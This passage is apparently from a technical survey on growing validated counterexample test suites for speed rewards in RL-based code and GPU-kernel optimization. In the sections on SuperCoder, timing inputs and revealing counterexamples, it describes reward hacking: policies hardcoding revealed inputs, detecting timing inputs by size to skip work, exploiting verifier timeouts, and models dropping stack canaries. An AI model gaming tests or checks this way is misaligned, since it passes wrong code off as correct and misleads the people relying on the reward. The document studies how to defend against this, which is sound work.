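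A counterexample is valid only if its input is allowed. For ordinary programming problems, *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) accepts a model-written input only if at least two reference programs finish and all that finish produce the same output. An optimizer usually has only one target program, so it can't make this comparison and needs a written description of the allowed shapes, number formats and values. For example, the rules of Zhang and colleagues would fix the shape at 256, so a failure on a row of three numbers would not be a counterexample.

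The target's output on a counterexample must be defined and repeatable. The optimizer should run the target several times with the same weights and discard the input if the target crashes or its results vary too much. Du and colleagues found two KernelBench problems where the target's outputs in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic differed by more than the test's tolerance, at 352 positions in one problem and 9,379 in the other. Tests on these problems can therefore reject correct kernels.

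**The difference must be larger than legitimate rounding.** This is the hardest check, and the last two parts of this section deal with it.

A failure must be reproducible, so the optimizer should save the complete input and run both programs on it again in a fresh process. Sarkar saves every failing input, which lets anyone repeat the test and get the same verdict. If a kernel fails on the same input only some of the time, it probably has a data race. That is a good reason to reject the kernel, but the input is a poor test because other kernels with the same fault may pass it by luck.

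### The kernels that refused 16-bit numbers

The study of 838 published kernels by Li and colleagues shows how much the first check matters. On five random inputs, 548 of the kernels passed, 177 failed and 113 gave no usable result. Broader tests then found failures in 498 of the 548 that had passed, but only 136 of those failed with 32-bit numbers, which the study treats as the kernels' native format. The other 362 failed only with 16-bit numbers.

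Of those 362 kernels, 359 failed to run. One of these replaces part of LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network. It matched the original on all 48 applicable 32-bit inputs but stopped with an error message when given 16-bit numbers. For most of these kernels, Li and colleagues found no established promise from the publishers to support 16-bit formats. The public evaluation of the largest collection used 32-bit numbers.

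Counting failures alone would make the 16-bit tests look like the best ones:

| Tests | Kernels that failed with 32-bit numbers | Kernels that failed only with 16-bit numbers | GPU hours per 1,000 kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 random inputs | 177 | not tested | 25 |
| 32 random inputs | 179 | not tested | 87 |
| Boundary values | 309 | not tested | 114 |
| Mainly 16-bit inputs | not tested | 682 | 24 |
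| Full suite | 313 | 379 | 78 |
| Suite guided by planted faults | 297 | 395 | 57 |

The 16-bit tests also used the least compute, because testing stopped at the first failure and most kernels failed almost at once. In the guided suite, the results of planted faults determined which tests ran first. This suite flagged the same 692 kernels as the full suite with 26% less compute. However, for 16 of the 548 accepted kernels, it found only a 16-bit failure where the full suite found a 32-bit one.

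Suppose an optimizer added all these inputs to its test suites without checking them, and a program received zero reward if it failed any test. Of the 548 accepted kernels, 412 had no known 32-bit failure, and 362 of these (88%) would lose their reward. A kernel that accepted 16-bit numbers but had an undiscovered 32-bit error would then receive more reward than a correct kernel that did not accept them. The policy could regain the reward by adding a branch that passes 16-bit inputs to PyTorch, without improving the 32-bit code that the reward was meant to improve.

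The same tests would be valid if the task required 16-bit support. The prompt should then include this requirement, since the policy can't be expected to infer it.

The 136 failures with 32-bit numbers also need checking. One ReLU kernel returns the right output but overwrites its input array. Overwriting changes nothing when every number is positive, and otherwise matters only if the surrounding program uses the original array again. Another program adds 10<sup>−12</sup> before taking a square root and dividing, so it places infinities differently from the target on extremely small inputs. This difference is arguably an improvement.

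The broader suites also flagged some kernels that were supposed to be correct. Of the 16 such kernels in Sarkar's collection, the full suite flagged 7, the guided suite flagged 2, and the random inputs flagged none. All of the full suite's failures involved numbers close to the largest that the format can hold. Li and colleagues did not keep the outputs, so nobody can tell whether the flagged kernels were actually wrong.

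### How much difference is rounding?

PyTorch's usual comparison accepts an output c when

$$|c - t| \le a + r\,|t|,$$

where t is the target's output, a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. KernelBench's older setting is 0.01 for both.

An error tolerance of 0.01 can be far too loose. Du and colleagues describe a softmax over 393,216 numbers, where the average output is about 0.0000025. A kernel that returns only zeros passes, because every error is much smaller than 0.01. The stronger tests of Zhang and colleagues caught 8.5 percentage points more faults than KernelBench's, and Du and colleagues attribute 4.0 of those points to the new inputs and 4.5 to the tighter tolerance.

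The same tolerance can also be too strict, especially when large numbers cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1,000,000 + 0.03) − 1,000,000 is 0, because the 0.03 is lost in the first step. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 0.03. Both orders are legitimate, but the results differ by more than 0.01. Du and colleagues found this effect in sums of 4,096 terms with mixed signs, where a correct kernel failed once they scaled the inputs by more than about 300. When all the terms had the same sign, much larger inputs were safe, because the tolerance grew with the total.

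One way to choose a better tolerance is to base it on the errors of correct kernels. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, measured these errors, took a value that 95% of the runs stayed below, and multiplied it by 1.5. For one attention kernel, this reduced the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.000023. Across seven faulty kernels, the share of failing runs rose from 73.2% to 82.4%, but there were also 20 false alarms in 1,882 runs of correct kernels. The method needs a correct fast kernel to measure, which an optimizer may not have yet.

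*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* uses a formula instead. For a sum of N numbers it allows an error of about

$$4\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{N} \times \text{scale},$$

where ε is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format (about 0.00000012 for 32 bits) and the scale is the typical size of the values. For 4,096 numbers, the limit is about 0.00003 times the scale. In the paper's calibration, a limit of this size was 110 times the error of a correct kernel and 76 times smaller than the error of a wrong one.

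A third method, from *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), measures the rounding error on each input. It runs the target in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and allows the candidate an error of about four times the difference between the two results, taken at the 99th percentile across the array. If the relative allowance exceeds 0.1%, the method leaves the comparison undecided. The method suits an optimizer because it needs only the target.

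Whatever the tolerance, each candidate's output should be compared with the target's output, not with another accepted candidate's. In an example from Li and colleagues, both tolerances are 0.01 and the target returns 1. Outputs of 1.019 and 0.981 both pass, but they would fail if compared with each other.

### Deciding on a mismatch of 0.000135

Li and colleagues left undecided whether one such input should join the suite. The task divides every number in an array of 1.88 billion elements by the array's norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. With random inputs between 0 and 1, no output is larger than about 0.00004, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass even with a tolerance of 0.0001. A test aimed at the last element of the array exposed a mismatch of 0.000135 in a single output, with both tolerances set to 0.0001.

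The input has the benchmark's usual shape and format, so it is allowed if the task accepts any finite values. The mismatch may still fail the replay check. In their experiments with planted faults, Li and colleagues had to discard a result from the same task and kind of test because the kernel's output at that position was not repeatable. We assume here that the mismatch does repeat and that the target gives a stable answer.

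The remaining possible explanation is rounding. The paper doesn't give the output, but a gap of 0.000135 exceeds the tolerance only if the output is below about 0.36. If the output were 0.2, the square-root formula would allow an error of 4 × 0.00000012 × 43,348 × 0.2, or about 0.004, which is thirty times the mismatch. But this limit is too loose to show whether rounding caused the mismatch, since it would also accept a norm that was 2% wrong. A GPU normally adds such a long list in many separate parts, which produces much less rounding error than one long running total.

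The better option is to run the target in 64-bit arithmetic and apply the rule from *KernelAudit*. The following numbers are invented, but both columns have the same gap between the target and the candidate:

| | Accurate target | Inaccurate target |
|---|---|---|
| Target in 64-bit arithmetic | 0.200000 | 0.200000 |
| Target in 32-bit arithmetic | 0.199990 | 0.199920 |
| Candidate | 0.200125 | 0.200055 |
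| Gap between candidate and 32-bit target | 0.000135 | 0.000135 |
| Target's own relative error | 0.005% | 0.04% |
| Four times that error | 0.02% | 0.16% |
| Decision | Add the input | Leave it out |

Every output is divided by the same norm, so an error in the norm produces the same relative error throughout the array. In the first column, the rule allows a difference of 0.02% of 0.2, or 0.00004. The mismatch is more than three times as large, so the candidate is wrong and the input is a useful test. In the second column, the allowance would be 0.16%, which exceeds the rule's 0.1% limit, so the comparison remains undecided. The candidate is closer to the 64-bit result than the target is in this case, so adding the input would penalize later candidates for being more accurate than the program they replace.

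## Building the growing suite into a speed reward

A validated counterexample helps training only if it changes the rewards for later programs, which it cannot do if the speed reward uses a fixed test suite. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with this kind of reward. The task is the same as STOKE's, and Alex Aiken co-wrote both *SuperCoder* and the first STOKE paper.

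### Nine tests per program

Wei and colleagues took C programs from CodeNet, a large collection of programming-contest submissions, and compiled them with gcc at its highest optimization setting. The resulting assembly targets average 130 lines and contain loops. The model is given the C source and the compiler's output, but none of the tests, and writes a new assembly program. The reward is the simple speed reward described earlier, which is zero if the new program fails to compile or fails any test, and otherwise equals the program's speedup over the target on those tests.

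There are 7,872 targets for training and 200 for evaluation, with about nine tests each. The test inputs came from an earlier data set, but Wei and colleagues replaced its expected outputs with those they got by running the targets, because many CodeNet programs do not correctly solve their contest problems.

Training started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model. One pass through the training set raised the share of the model's programs that pass every test from 61.4% to 95.0%, and the average speedup over gcc from 1.10 to 1.46. A failed or slower program counts as 1 in this average, since a user could keep the compiler's version. With a different reward, which gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, the average speedup reached only 1.38.

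The 95.0% is a pass rate on about nine inputs per program. Wei and colleagues report that the evaluation tests execute 96.2% of the lines and 87.3% of the branches, but coverage is weak evidence that optimized code is correct. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4 replaces a bit-counting loop with `popcnt`, as in the STOKE tutorial. If it had chosen the 32-bit version, a couple of small inputs would have executed every line of both programs without exposing the error. Weak suites are common in this kind of training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

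Wei and colleagues relied on tests because existing equivalence checkers for assembly can't handle the control flow in their programs. Without a complete verifier, a test suite can still grow by adding counterexamples from a fuzzer or a second model.

### The modified loop

The version below keeps SuperCoder's reward and lets the tests change:

```
for each update:
    for each target T in the batch:
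        sample 8 candidates from the policy
        run them on T's correctness tests; failures earn 0
        time T and the passers on separate timing inputs
        repeat until the checks find nothing new or the budget runs out:
            pick the passers most worth verifying
            search each of them for an input x on which it differs from T
            if x passes the validity checks:
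                add x to T's suite and raise the suite's version number
                run all remaining passers on x; failures earn 0
        give each surviving passer its speedup
    compute the advantages and update the policy
```

Timing comes before verification because the speedups show which programs would earn the most reward if correct. The inner loop repeats because refuting the fastest program leaves the next fastest in first place, and that program may be wrong in a different way.

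The closest precedent, *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), rewards correctness alone. It trains one model to write programs from descriptions and another to read those programs and write tests that break them. A reference solution checks every test. Tests that a program fails go into a "Mistake Book" for that task, and later programs for the same task are also run on them. *Code-A1* uses separate models because a single model doing both jobs could earn easy rewards by writing trivial tests for its own code.

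The suite can also grow before training starts. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveCoder*, had eight models write 64 programs per problem and another model write tests aimed at those programs' weaknesses. Three rounds raised the average from 10.8 tests per problem to 35.0. This is simpler to run because the reward stays fixed during training. But the tests target the mistakes of those eight models, and a policy trained with a speed reward may find shortcuts that none of them used.

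A model that searches for counterexamples needs its own reward. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), a test gets a reward of 1 only if a correct program passes it and a given wrong program fails it. Small models almost never produce such a test at first, so training begins with a stage that rewards any valid test. The problem is easier in optimization, where the model only has to find the input.

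The validity checks matter as much here as they did for the kernels that did not accept 16-bit numbers. In roughly a quarter of SuperCoder's evaluation programs, Claude Opus 4 removed the stack canary, a safety check that stops a program when an input has overrun the memory set aside for it. This changes the program's behavior only on overlong inputs, where the target stops with an error and the new program continues with damaged memory. A fuzzer would find such inputs quickly, but they belong in the suite only if the task allows them. Somebody has to decide whether it does before training, because that determines whether the reward for removing the canary is the speedup or zero.

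### What one counterexample does to a group

Wei and colleagues trained their model with two algorithms and got nearly the same results. One of them, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes the effect of a changed reward easy to calculate. It samples several programs for the same target and gives each an advantage, which *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) writes as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

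As before, programs that score above average become more likely. Suppose seven programs in a group of eight are correct and earn 1.1, and the eighth is wrong but passes its tests and earns 10. The mean reward is 2.21 and the standard deviation is 2.94.

| Reward of the wrong program | Its advantage | Advantage of each correct program |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (undetected) | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1.2 (undetected) | +2.65 | −0.38 |
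| 0 (refuted and rescored) | −2.65 | +0.38 |

One counterexample reverses the direction of the update for all eight programs. Without it, training discourages the seven correct ones.

The middle row shows that the size of the false speedup makes no difference. A single outlier in a group of n programs always gets an advantage of √(n − 1), or its negative, however far it lies from the rest, so capping the speedup has no effect. The size does matter in some versions of GRPO, which don't divide by the standard deviation. There, the undetected program gets +7.79 and the refuted one gets −0.96, so one undetected program outweighs eight refuted ones. Capping the speedup at 2 would reduce the +7.79 to +0.79.

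Finding a shortcut late is a problem under either version. If all eight programs use the shortcut, they all earn 10 and every advantage is zero. After a counterexample, they all earn 0 and every advantage is still zero, so training doesn't steer the policy away from the shortcut. If one of the eight is correct, rescoring gives it an advantage of +2.65. The loop should therefore find a shortcut while the policy still sometimes writes programs that don't use it.

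The loop must also score all eight programs on the same version of the suite. Suppose two wrong programs share a fault and get rewards of 10 and 6, while the six correct programs get 1.1. The verifier refutes the faster wrong program. If the loop changes only that program's reward, the other wrong program ranks first, with an advantage of +2.59. If the loop runs the new test on the whole group, both wrong programs get −1.73 and the correct ones get +0.58. The extra runs take little compute, because programs that failed the old version also fail the larger one and don't need to be run again.

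### Which programs to verify

Verification is slow, so STOKE ran tests before its prover. Suppose each update uses 500 candidates, 200 of them pass the tests, and each verification check takes 30 seconds. Thirty seconds is realistic, since DIRIGO typically needed about 20 seconds to record a pair of GPU programs and find a bug.

| Programs verified | Processor time per update | Over SuperCoder's 492 updates |
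|---|---|---|
| All 500 candidates | 15,000 seconds | 85 days |
| The 200 that pass | 6,000 seconds | 34 days |
| The 20 fastest that pass | 600 seconds | 3.4 days |

These times are for one processor core, and the checks can run in parallel. The first option wastes most of its computation, because 300 of the programs get no reward anyway. The second takes a lot of computation but could still be feasible. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) estimates that one training run made 199,662 calls to the verifier of Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. At 30 seconds each, that many calls would take 64 cores about a day.

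Checking only the fastest programs saves time, but with GRPO it is better to check the fastest passing program in each group than the 20 fastest in the whole batch. GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so a wrong program that earns 1.2 among seven that earn 1.1 gets the same advantage as it would if it earned 10, yet it would never be among the 20 fastest in the batch. With groups of eight, 500 candidates make about 62 groups, so checking one program per group takes around 1,900 seconds per update.

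Random checks are a poor deterrent on their own. If the loop verifies each passer with probability p, and verification always finds the error, a wrong program with speedup s earns (1 − p)s on average. That is less than a correct program's speedup h only if

$$p > 1 - \frac{h}{s}.$$

For h = 1.1 and s = 10, the loop would have to verify 89% of the passers; for s = 1.3, only 15%.

But this calculation assumes a fixed suite, where the loop has to catch every wrong program separately. In a growing suite, one catch also stops later programs that fail on the same input. If the loop checks a random 10% of passing programs, a recurring shortcut is rewarded about nine times on average before the first catch, and not after that. A sensible mixture is to verify every group's leader and a small random sample of the rest. The sample also gives an unbiased picture of the wrong programs that still pass.

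### What a timeout earns

The verifier often reaches its time limit without an answer. Two systems treat this case in opposite ways. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, have a language model write Python functions that guide a planning program towards its goal, and they count a check that runs for 30 seconds without finding a fault as a pass. Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026), in *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, have models translate particle-physics code for GPUs, and they do not accept a translation if any mandatory check fails or remains unresolved.

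The lenient rule is reasonable for Pereira and colleagues. Even a modest planning task can have exponentially many paths to examine, so a strict rule might reject everything. Their model also wrote at most 11 programs in any run, with no training in between, so it couldn't learn to exploit slow checks. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can learn this, and if a program gets the full speedup reward when the verifier times out, training will produce more code that the verifier can't analyse.

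Giving no reward without a proof has the opposite fault, because it would steer a policy towards the simple rewrites that a verifier can handle. *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) already uses a verifier to guide reinforcement learning for compiler optimization. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) reports that this verifier is Alive2, and that Alive2 accepts only 38.2% of the test programs of a related system, LLM-Vectorizer.

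Under GRPO, giving an undecided program a reward of 1, the same as for copying the target, can penalize it as much as a refutation would. If the other seven programs earn 1.1, the undecided one gets an advantage of −2.65, exactly as if the verifier had refuted it. To keep the program from influencing the policy in either direction, the loop has to leave it out of the update or, equivalently, give it the average reward of the others. The loop can queue the program for a longer check, and any counterexample found later still improves the suite.

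### One task or many

A counterexample added to one target's suite can only help later in training if training returns to that target. SuperCoder's training visits each target once, so a new test would correct the rewards of the current group and then never run again. Code-A1's training lasted 111 updates, and its Mistake Book took effect at update 38, after the first pass through the tasks, which left about two more visits per task.

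The alternative is to turn the input into a template. For the ReLU shortcut, the template would be "keep the shape and make the values negative", and the loop can apply it to every target that takes an array. Each new input needs one run of the target and its own validity checks. If a target takes a square root, negative values give invalid results, so the loop discards those inputs.

There is some evidence that a generalized counterexample is more informative than a single one. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) asked language models to work out regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings) from examples. After a wrong guess, the models received either individual strings that the guess got wrong or clusters such as `S[0-9]#run`, which stands for ten strings. On patterns of medium difficulty, the models succeeded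 in 47.6% of runs with individual strings and 85.7% with clusters. Each figure comes from only 21 runs, and the clusters served as advice, not as tests.

Jha and colleagues go further by deriving restrictions from failures. When a translated program breaks a requirement, their system records which combination of choices caused the conflict and under what assumptions, checks the record, and blocks that combination in later candidates. The share of proposals that passed the correctness checks was 55% without these records and 90% with them, but the experiment was tiny, using about 13 cents' worth of model calls. Restrictions are also riskier than tests because they reject programs without running them, so an overly broad restriction would exclude correct optimizations.

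### Versions, order and pruning

Old rewards become unreliable as the suite grows. Many training systems store programs and their rewards for later use, or let some machines generate programs while others are still processing earlier ones. If a program earned a reward of 10 by taking a shortcut, the stored reward will keep reinforcing that shortcut in the policy even after the suite includes a test that catches it. The remedy is to store each program with its running time and the suite's version number, and to run the program on the newer tests before using it again.

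Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, distrust old rewards for a separate reason. The load on their timing machines changes, so speeds measured at different times are not quite comparable. They discard samples more than 30 updates old, which improved their scores by 5%, and they never replay stored rewards. They also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, partly because it would give too much weight to groups whose rewards differ only because of a single timing fluctuation.

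Data for ordinary fine-tuning needs the same care. Wei and colleagues also trained a version of their model by sampling eight programs per target and imitating the best one. If a later counterexample refutes a program in a dataset built this way, the program must be removed. Model updates that already used it are harder to undo without returning to an earlier copy of the model.

Version numbers also make training curves readable. When Ruan and colleagues tested a fixed pool of programs on their successive suites, the pass rate fell from 43.8% to 31.2%. During training, the same effect would look like a policy getting worse, so two copies of the policy are comparable only on the same version of the suite.

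The order of the tests affects how long evaluation takes but not its result. Under an all-or-nothing reward, evaluation can stop at the first failure, so the loop should start with the tests most likely to fail, which will usually be the newest counterexamples. Correct programs still have to run on every test, so the time to evaluate them grows with the suite.

That is a reason to prune, but the pruning rules in the two precedents suit a speed reward badly. Code-A1 deletes a test from the Mistake Book once the current programs pass it. This is fairly safe when only correctness is rewarded, because failing the test again would earn nothing. With a speed reward, the old shortcut is still faster than the correct program, so the policy can raise its reward by returning to the shortcut once the test is gone.

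Ruan and colleagues remove tests that fewer than 10% of programs pass, because they consider such tests probably wrong. That is reasonable when a model has guessed the expected output. In optimization, the expected output comes from the target program, and a valid test that nearly every program fails may have exposed a common shortcut. They also keep at most five tests with the same pattern of passes and failures, but tests that share a pattern so far can give different results on the next program. For example, the STOKE inputs described earlier, which each differ from a special number in one bit, would all share a pattern until some candidate ignored one particular bit.

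Running old tests less often is safer than deleting them. The loop could give each program a random tenth of the tests that no program has failed recently, and give the leader of each group the full suite. If any program failed an old test, that test would move back to the front, and the whole group would have to run on it.

### Separate inputs for timing

SuperCoder uses the same tests to check outputs and to measure speed. If the suite grew, each new counterexample would change every program's measured speedup. Suppose a target takes 1 second on a large input and a correct candidate takes 0.5, a speedup of 2. The suite then gains 20 small counterexamples. Both programs take 0.05 seconds on each, nearly all of it startup time. The totals become 2 seconds and 1.5, and the speedup falls to 1.33, so training would favor the candidate less even though it is no slower than before.

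Chambon and colleagues separated correctness tests from speed tests because the usual tests ran too briefly to time reliably. They built DMC-Optim, a set of 2,723 contest problems with 430,215 new correctness tests and 352,740 larger inputs for measuring speed. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so a disturbance of a few hundredths of a second could decide which program looked faster. Correct human solutions differed enough in running time to be ranked on at most 3.8% of problems with the original tests, compared with 48.2% with the larger inputs. The team also had to move the timing to dedicated machines, because rerunning unchanged code on the training machines shifted its rank among human solutions by an average of 41 percentage points.

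Their models write solutions from a description instead of rewriting a target program. A solution's speed is measured by its rank among human submissions. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B on the DMC-Optim test problems.

| Reward in training | Correct | Correct and in the faster half |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% |
| Correctness, all new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% |
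| Running time of correct programs, original tests | 44.9% | 18.9% |
| Running time of correct programs, large inputs | 43.1% | 21.7% |
| 1 point for correctness and a fastest-30% rank together | 46.2% | 31.3% |
| Separate points for correctness and for speed | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Speed alone | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The new tests account for the small gain in correctness, but most of the gain in speed came from the way the reward uses them. On a larger model, CWM 32B, the same reward raised the share of solutions that were correct and in the faster half from 30.7% to 50.4%. Scoring correctness and speed separately did badly because a fast but wrong program could still earn points for speed. Wei and colleagues' weaker result with partial credit is consistent with this, although they gave credit for tests passed, not for speed.

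The best-performing reward in the table is a yes-or-no threshold. Graded versions did worse, which Chambon and colleagues attribute to timing noise. A threshold also limits the damage from false positives, since a wrong program with a 374-fold speedup gets no more reward than a correct one that reaches the fastest 30%.

If the correctness tests and timing inputs are separate, a program can tell them apart by size, do the full computation on the small correctness tests and skip it on the large timing inputs, much as GPT-5.5's ReLU program did with array shapes. The loop should therefore also compare the outputs on the timing inputs, and some correctness tests should have the same shape as a timing input but different values.

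### Should the policy see the counterexamples?

So far the counterexamples have affected only the reward. The loop could also put them in the prompt and ask the model for a corrected program. Iago's developers found that this did not work at all for compiler optimizations, but two other studies from 2026 report large gains.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, models given randomly chosen labelled strings found the hardest of the simple patterns in 3.2% of runs (2 of 63). The rate rose to 23.8% with clusters of counterexamples in the prompt, and to 38.1% when the models could also reflect on their mistakes and repair their answers several times. On patterns closer to those in real software, the three rates were 38.9%, 68.5% and 74.1%. In each case, more than half of the improvement therefore came from the counterexamples and the rest from extra computation.

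Pereira and colleagues show the model the exact state in which its function leaves the planner stuck. Their method needed an average of 3.4 programs per run, compared with a fixed 25 for the best earlier method. Its functions solved an average of 623.3 of 900 test problems over three runs, while the earlier method solved 573. Part of the saving in programs comes from having a check that shows when to stop. When they replaced the counterexamples with a report of which problem had failed and how much searching it had taken, the score dropped to 412.3 with the same simple search. They also asked the model for functions suited to a different search method in that version, so the drop can't be attributed to losing the counterexamples alone.

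In both studies, the model had little to gain from special-casing the inputs it saw. Liu and colleagues compared each guess with the target on all possible strings, so a pattern that fit only the examples never counted as a success. But they noticed that models with few examples tended to write long, overly specific patterns, and that this tendency faded as counterexamples accumulated. Pereira and colleagues tested on much larger problems than those in the prompts, and only one of 2,700 test runs failed because the function left the planner stuck.

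A speed reward that relies on tests is more exposed to hardcoded answers. Suppose the prompt reveals that the `popcntl` program from the STOKE tutorial is wrong on 2<sup>32</sup>. The model can add one line that returns 1 for that input and change nothing else. The new program passes the old tests and the new one and is almost as fast as before, but it is still wrong on 2<sup>33</sup>. Ye and colleagues conclude that revealing inputs is unsafe when tests decide acceptance, because a program can store the answers.

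A template can provide some of the benefit at less risk. The loop can show the model 2<sup>32</sup>, then score its next program on other numbers with 1s in the upper half, which it keeps hidden from the model. Jha and colleagues similarly keep the results of their final validation inputs out of the search.

Hidden tests also leak a little information through the rewards. Chambon and colleagues sample 16 programs per problem and pass through their training set about 30 times, so the policy receives about 480 rewards per problem, each based on how a program did on the hidden tests. Learning a particular test this way is much slower than reading it in a prompt, but a long training run gives the policy many attempts.

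When acceptance requires a proof, the inputs can be public. The agents that Ye and colleagues studied had to supply a machine-checked proof that the new program gives the same output as the old one on every input. They did this, with some speedup, for 156 of 189 small Lean functions. With such a proof, a special case is a legitimate optimization. The program can test whether an input has a convenient property, such as being a sorted list, and run a fast method if it does or the original code if it doesn't.

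## Judging when the test suite is strong enough

A growing test suite can replace most of the verifier's checks once nearly every program that passes it is correct. The number of tests doesn't show when that has happened, because a hundred counterexamples may all expose the same fault. Ray and Thakkar (2026) add in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that a counterexample proves a program can fail but doesn't show how often. Random tests provide that information, within limits.

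### What a pass is worth

Suppose a candidate is wrong on a fraction e of the allowed inputs, and each test is drawn independently at random from those inputs. One test misses the error with probability 1 − e, so the candidate passes all n tests with probability (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>.

| Share of inputs on which the candidate is wrong | Survives 32 tests | Survives 300 tests | Survives 1,840 tests |
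|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.034 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1% | 0.725 | 0.049 | 0.00000001 |
| 0.1% | 0.968 | 0.741 | 0.159 |
| 0.01% | 0.997 | 0.970 | 0.832 |

With STOKE's default of 32 tests, a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs usually passes.

A training run produces many wrong programs, and the suite should reject them all. If there are K of them, each wrong on at least a share e of inputs, the probability that at least one survives is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities:

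$$K(1-e)^n \;\le\; K\exp(-en).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability d gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(K/d)}{e}.$$

For a million wrong programs, with e and d both 0.01, about 1,840 tests are enough. Doubling the number of programs adds only 69 tests, but halving e doubles the total.

The bound covers all K programs at once, so it holds even if the policy learns which programs pass and chooses among them. But K must then be the number of wrong programs the policy could write. There are 256<sup>1000</sup> possible files of 1,000 bytes, and covering them all would take about 555,000 tests. At 7 milliseconds per run, roughly how long PyTorch's ReLU takes, testing each candidate would take about 65 minutes.

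*SynGuar* (Wang, Baluta and colleagues, 2021) makes the same bound practical by counting the programs that still fit the examples. In one task, the program must put commas between the first four words of a text. After one example, about 10<sup>42</sup> programs in the synthesizer's small language still fit, and the bound would require some 2,000 more examples to keep the error below 5% with 98% confidence. After twelve examples, only 18 programs fit, and 137 more examples are enough. The method found the right program on 14 of 16 such tasks, while the same synthesizer with four random examples found none. Nobody can count the programs a language model might still write, so this method doesn't work for a speed reward.

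The bound also does not cover programs that are wrong on less than a share e of inputs. Rejecting the candidate in the STOKE discussion that fails on a single 32-bit number would take about 20 billion random tests for a 99% chance of success. The share of inputs on which a program is wrong also depends on where the tests come from. For GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut, that share is zero on KernelBench's inputs.

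Proofs can reduce the number of test runs needed to bound rare errors. Ray and Thakkar use a solver on the parts of the input space it can handle, then draw random inputs only from the rest. Showing by sampling alone that a program fails on at most one input in a billion takes three billion runs without a failure. If a solver has already proved the program correct on all but a millionth of the inputs, 3,000 such runs on the remaining inputs give the same assurance.

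### Why counterexamples don't count as random tests

The verifier chooses each counterexample because it refutes one particular candidate, so the formula for random tests doesn't apply to counterexamples. In the rounding example, the program that returns its input unchanged passes all six final tests, although it is wrong on seven eighths of the inputs. It would pass six random tests only about once in 262,000 tries.

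Counterexamples can also be far more effective than random tests, as with the 33 inputs that refuted every program ignoring some bits of a 32-bit number. The number needed depends on the teaching dimension of the class of candidates, a measure Jha and Seshia use, rather than on the share of inputs each candidate gets wrong.

Even randomly generated tests can be worth less than their number suggests. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, estimate that n tests whose results have an average correlation ρ are worth only about

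$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, no number of tests is worth more than 20. The formula is an approximation, and for one fixed program, truly independent inputs would have no such ceiling. It describes a generator that keeps producing similar inputs, or an average over programs of which some fail easily and others almost never.

### The wall that random runs rarely hit

In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (2026) tested the survival formula in a setting with an optimizer. A language model writes a program that simulates a physical system, and a planner uses the simulation to choose its actions. The system accepts the program if it matches the real dynamics on 40 random runs. In the main example, a cart moves along a track with a wall, and about 1% of random runs hit the wall. A simulator without the wall is exactly right on all the remaining runs.

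The formula predicts that such a simulator passes with probability (1 − r)<sup>40</sup>, where r is the share of runs that hit the wall. The measured r gives a predicted pass rate of 66.2%, and the simulator passed 66.7% of 300 independent trials.

The faulty simulation showed a large reward beyond the wall, so the planner drove the cart into the wall and triggered the otherwise rare error in every episode. Its average return was 0.02, compared with 17.77 for the same planner with a correct simulator. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a smaller version wrote the simulators without being told about the wall, every program they produced from the 20 sets of training runs with no collision lacked the wall, passed its tests and misled the planner.

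Like the planner, a policy with a speed reward searches for whatever the score overvalues, so an error that affects 1% of random tests can affect most of what the optimizer produces. Aguilar Martín designed the simulated systems to show this effect, so the study supports the mechanism but not any estimate of how often it occurs in practice. The study also compares its procedure with CEGIS. A complete verifier can show that no counterexamples exist, but finding none in a random sample does not.

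### The share of passing programs that the verifier refutes

A more useful stopping measure is the share of newly passing candidates that the verifier refutes. In each round, the loop estimates this share by sending a random sample to the verifier. The share should fall if the suite is improving.

Suppose the verifier checks 300 randomly chosen candidates that pass the test suite and refutes none. If the true refutation rate were 1%, this would happen only 4.9% of the time, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 1%. In general, the limit is about 3/n after n checks with no refutations, a rule Ray and Thakkar also use.

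The 300 programs should come from different targets, because programs for the same target often share a mistake. With eight programs per target and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, 300 programs provide about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the limit rises to 4.5%.

Stopping at the first clean round weakens the result too. If the rate stays at 1%, each round has a 4.9% chance of looking clean, and there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten rounds will. Ray and Thakkar avoid this with confidence intervals that remain valid whenever the user stops. A simpler remedy is to plan for ten rounds and allow each a tenth of the 5% error, which raises the number of clean checks needed in one round to about 530.

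### When a low refutation rate misleads

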